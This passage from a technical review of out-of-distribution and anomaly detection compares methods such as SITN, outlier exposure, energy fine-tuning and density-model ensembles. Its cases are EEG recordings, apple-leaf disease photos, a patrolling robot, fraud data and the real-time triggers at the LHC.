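Likelihood fails here much as it does on images. Removing high frequencies smooths the signal, and at the strongest setting likelihood's AUROC fell to 0.016. The classifier's confidence was almost useless for detection, and three other scores based on the classifier's outputs averaged no more than 0.55. SITN did best at every setting, although it reached only 0.604 on the mildest removal of low frequencies. On a second hospital's recordings, SITN averaged 0.911 and DoSE 0.836, but DoSE was slightly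 ahead at six of the 15 settings. Bomatter and Gouk are two of SITN's three designers, so a test by another group would be valuable.

They also measured how detection affects diagnostic accuracy. The classifier was right on 80.5% of ordinary segments. When half the segments had the wrong sampling rate, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies about 54.5% on the altered half, barely better than chance. Rejecting the segments that SITN flagged restored accuracy to 80.7%, and the reported figures imply that SITN caught more than 99% of the altered ones.

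Rejecting low-confidence predictions raised accuracy on ordinary segments to 83.8%, because it removed difficult cases, but accuracy on the mixture reached only 69.3%. The classifier was confident about 90% of the altered segments and 88% of the ordinary ones. Combining confidence-based rejection with out-of-distribution detection gave 84.1% accuracy with or without altered segments. A hospital would therefore want both, since out-of-distribution detection catches unfamiliar recordings and confidence-based rejection catches ambiguous cases.

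This example used the most extreme sampling error, which SITN detects almost perfectly, so other faults may do more damage before they are detected. Unfamiliar data also don't always lead to wrong answers. In a smaller experiment, Bomatter and Gouk trained on one person's recordings and tested on eight others. SITN clearly separated all eight from the training person, but the classifier was more accurate on two of them than on the person it had trained on, so abstaining on everyone unfamiliar would have discarded good predictions.

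SITN worked surprisingly well when the flow was trained on only 125 segments from 25 people, and adding people helped more than adding segments from the same people. The study didn't include density-model ensembles or outlier exposure, so it can't show whether a hospital with more resources would benefit from them.

### Diseased apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, May 2026) used a classifier that sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. Shah started with a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on 8,527 leaf photographs. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a public collection chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. The test outliers came from other datasets of cars, textures and flowers. Shah trained everything on a single Apple M2 GPU, a chip found in ordinary laptops.

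| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy on leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | None | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | None | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 1,600 images | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 1,600 images | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 92.3% |
| Unlabelled mixture | 1,600 images mixed with leaves | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 91.6% |
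| Explicit outlier class | 1,600 images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 94.4% |

The middle columns are AUROCs. Energy is a score that depends on the overall size of the classifier's logits, and the fine-tuning pushes it in opposite directions for leaves and outliers. The unlabelled mixture uses the same idea as the mixed sample of Blanchard and colleagues. About half of the mixture is outliers, a larger share than in many real systems.

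The explicit outlier class did far better than anything else and slightly improved accuracy on leaves. Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also marked as outliers, so the explicit class needs no more data than they do. Shah still sets it aside as an upper bound, arguing that labelled outliers are rarely available. The explicit class probably did so well because leaf photographs all look much alike, and a network with ImageNet features can easily learn to tell them from everything else.

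Telling an apple leaf from a pear leaf, or a known disease from a new one, would be much harder. Shah lists other crops among the likely inputs to an orchard system, but none of the three test sets consists of other crops' leaves. The near-perfect scores therefore show that 1,600 free images are enough to reject irrelevant photographs, but not that a grower could rely on the detector to spot an unfamiliar disease.

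Growers without outliers can use other methods. Replacing the usual output layer, in which the classes compete, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class raised the AUROC on flowers to 0.794. Comparing an image's features with those of its five nearest training images gave an AUROC of 0.81, about the same as outlier exposure. The size of these gains is uncertain because Shah gives the baseline AUROC on flowers as 0.415 in one place and 0.58 in another. The two add up to about 1, so one of them may come from a score with its sign reversed.

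Most of the problems arose during training. Training with outlier exposure from the start didn't converge reliably on a dataset of this size, so Shah fine-tuned an already trained classifier with a low learning rate instead. Early attempts with the unlabelled mixture reduced validation accuracy by 20%, until Shah added a limit that the original method doesn't have.

### A patrolling robot

In an older experiment, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) combined outlier exposure with a flow (*An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*). They drove a small wheeled robot along corridors in offices and university buildings. Its camera recorded 105,122 normal frames and 27,716 frames showing 16 types of anomaly, such as water on the floor, open doors and a defocused lens. The researchers staged most of the anomalies themselves.

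An autoencoder trained on normal frames compressed each image to 128 numbers, which a RealNVP flow modelled. Without outliers, the flow's AUROC was 0.73. Adding 18,201 anomalous frames and a margin loss like that of Hendrycks and colleagues raised it to 0.80. An ordinary classifier trained on the same frames scored 0.73. Just 64 anomalous frames raised the flow's AUROC to 0.75, and the gains levelled off after about 1,000.

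Mantegazza and colleagues also trained the flow on some types of anomaly and tested it on the rest. Exposure didn't hurt detection of the unseen types, but it helped only a little, and only when training included more than six types. Most of the benefit was on types the flow had already seen. Staging puddles and open doors is therefore worthwhile if the robot is likely to meet them, but it does little to help the robot detect other types of anomaly.

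### Time and computing power

The extra computation an ensemble needs is a serious obstacle for large image models but trivial for small ones. The robot's flow took 20 minutes to train on a 2018 gaming GPU and 5 milliseconds to score a frame. Five such flows would take 100 minutes to train, compared with about 100 hours for five flow matching models. The five flows could still score 40 frames a second. The fraud models are even smaller, but ensembling them improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

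The tightest time limits are in particle physics. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider can't store every collision, so a system called a trigger selects which ones to keep within microseconds. CMS, one of the collider's large experiments, runs an anomaly detector called AXOL1TL in its trigger. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) puts the time limit for an early version at 50 nanoseconds. The designers met this limit by running only the encoder of a VAE. Scoring one image with five flow matching models takes about 1.8 seconds, which is 36 million times the limit.

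Another CMS detector, CICADA, uses a small student network trained to predict the score of a larger autoencoder. The student takes 81.25 nanoseconds to run. Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the two shortcuts in *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* and found that combining them gave the smallest models, which performed as well as the full VAE and sometimes better. A student could presumably learn an ensemble's score in the same way. The ensemble would still have to be trained, but scoring new inputs would no longer require most of the computation.

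### Retraining when the data change

A fraud classifier can't learn about a new scheme until labels arrive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision for payments and 12 to 36 months after it for consumer loans. In the meantime, a density model can still flag unusual payments. *ChequeMark* (2026), a paper on deposit fraud, gives this as the main reason to use unsupervised methods alongside classifiers.

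Density models still need retraining, because normal behaviour changes too. Shoppers spend differently in December, and a hospital may buy new equipment. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) notes that a new kind of normal behaviour and a real anomaly can look the same when they first appear. An operator who retrains on unchecked recent data may therefore teach the model that a new fraud is normal, but waiting to check the data will lead to more false alarms.

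A large ensemble also takes a long time to retrain. Updating five flow matching models every week would keep one GPU busy for 100 of the week's 168 hours. Repeating outlier exposure takes only about 30 minutes for the robot's flow, and the operator can reuse the auxiliary outliers as long as none of them has become normal. A general background model can also stay the same when the in-distribution model changes.

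Sometimes a new threshold is enough. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) tests a controller that adjusts a trigger, including its anomaly detector, as conditions change. The method worked on public CMS data but is still a proof of concept.

### Finding outliers

A bank or a robot operator can collect a few outliers of its own even without a large public collection like those for photographs, and 64 outliers helped in the robot study. Physicists searching for new particles can't collect any, because nobody has ever seen an example.

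Physicists have found ways to work without one. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes a search for unknown heavy particles that decay into two jets (sprays of other particles). Some of its methods train a classifier to separate two unlabelled samples of real collisions, one of which would contain more of the new particle if it existed. This is close to the mixed-sample method of Blanchard and colleagues. Another method trains flows on simulated signals, so its designers have to guess roughly what the particle would look like.

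The search found no significant sign of a new particle. In simulations, all five of its methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the jets' internal structure. For one complicated signal, the best result was a 6.4-fold reduction in the signal strength needed for a discovery. The methods were still less sensitive than a search designed for one known signal. Physicists also checked the approach by hiding the labels of the top quark, a known particle, and using the classifier to rediscover it. A bank could run an equivalent check by removing one known type of fraud from the training data and testing whether the detector finds it.

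### Setting a threshold

Operators can set a threshold without example outliers by deciding how many false alarms they can handle. The fraud dataset contains about 142,000 payments a day. A team that can review 500 alerts a day would flag the most suspicious 0.35% of payments. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day, compared with about 246 actual frauds.

In the EEG study, Bomatter and Gouk set SITN's threshold on ordinary recordings with a target of 1% false alarms and measured 1.5% on new patients. At that rate, an hour-long ordinary recording, which contains 1,800 two-second segments, would have about 27 flagged segments on average. A hospital would also need a rule for how many flags make a whole recording suspect.

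To derive the share of outliers that SITN misses, Bomatter and colleagues had to assume that the outliers' latent vectors are Gaussian with the wrong variance. A few real outliers give only a rough estimate of a detector's performance. *AIBL* (2026) describes a fraud detector that compares payments with stored normal ones, but chooses its threshold on a sample with 980 normal payments and 20 known frauds. If the detector catches 80% of frauds, an estimate of that rate from 20 frauds has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and it does not measure how well the detector catches new schemes.

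Altering normal data on purpose, as in the EEG study, is a useful compromise when a hospital can't list every fault in advance. The hospital can simulate a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes and measure how well its detector catches them before either happens in real recordings. If it uses the results to choose the detector's settings, the altered recordings become validation outliers.

### Detectors in service

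Most of the published evidence on these methods comes from benchmarks. None of the fraud, EEG, plant or robot experiments involved a detector in routine use, and companies that run one have little reason to publish its error rates.

The CMS trigger is a well-documented exception. AXOL1TL and CICADA ran throughout data taking in 2024 and, according to Vami, selected more than four billion collisions for storage. The collisions that only these detectors selected made up less than 1% of the trigger's total rate. Known particles such as the Z boson stand out among the events that AXOL1TL selected, which suggests that it picks physically interesting collisions. Physicists have not yet searched those events for signatures that ordinary triggers would miss, so the share of real anomalies that the detectors catch is unknown.

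ATLAS, another large experiment at the collider, has deployed a detector called GELATO more cautiously. In *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, Giacalone (2026) reports that GELATO selects one collision a second at its first stage, where the target is 500 a second, and one every ten seconds at its second, where the target is 10 a second.

The CMS detectors train only on ordinary collisions, with no auxiliary outliers or background model, but physicists use simulated signals to compare versions. Giacalone reports that, for most simulated signals, AXOL1TL's fifth version catches more events than its fourth at the same trigger rate, and that a sixth is in development. If such comparisons decide which version goes into service, the simulated signals serve as validation outliers.
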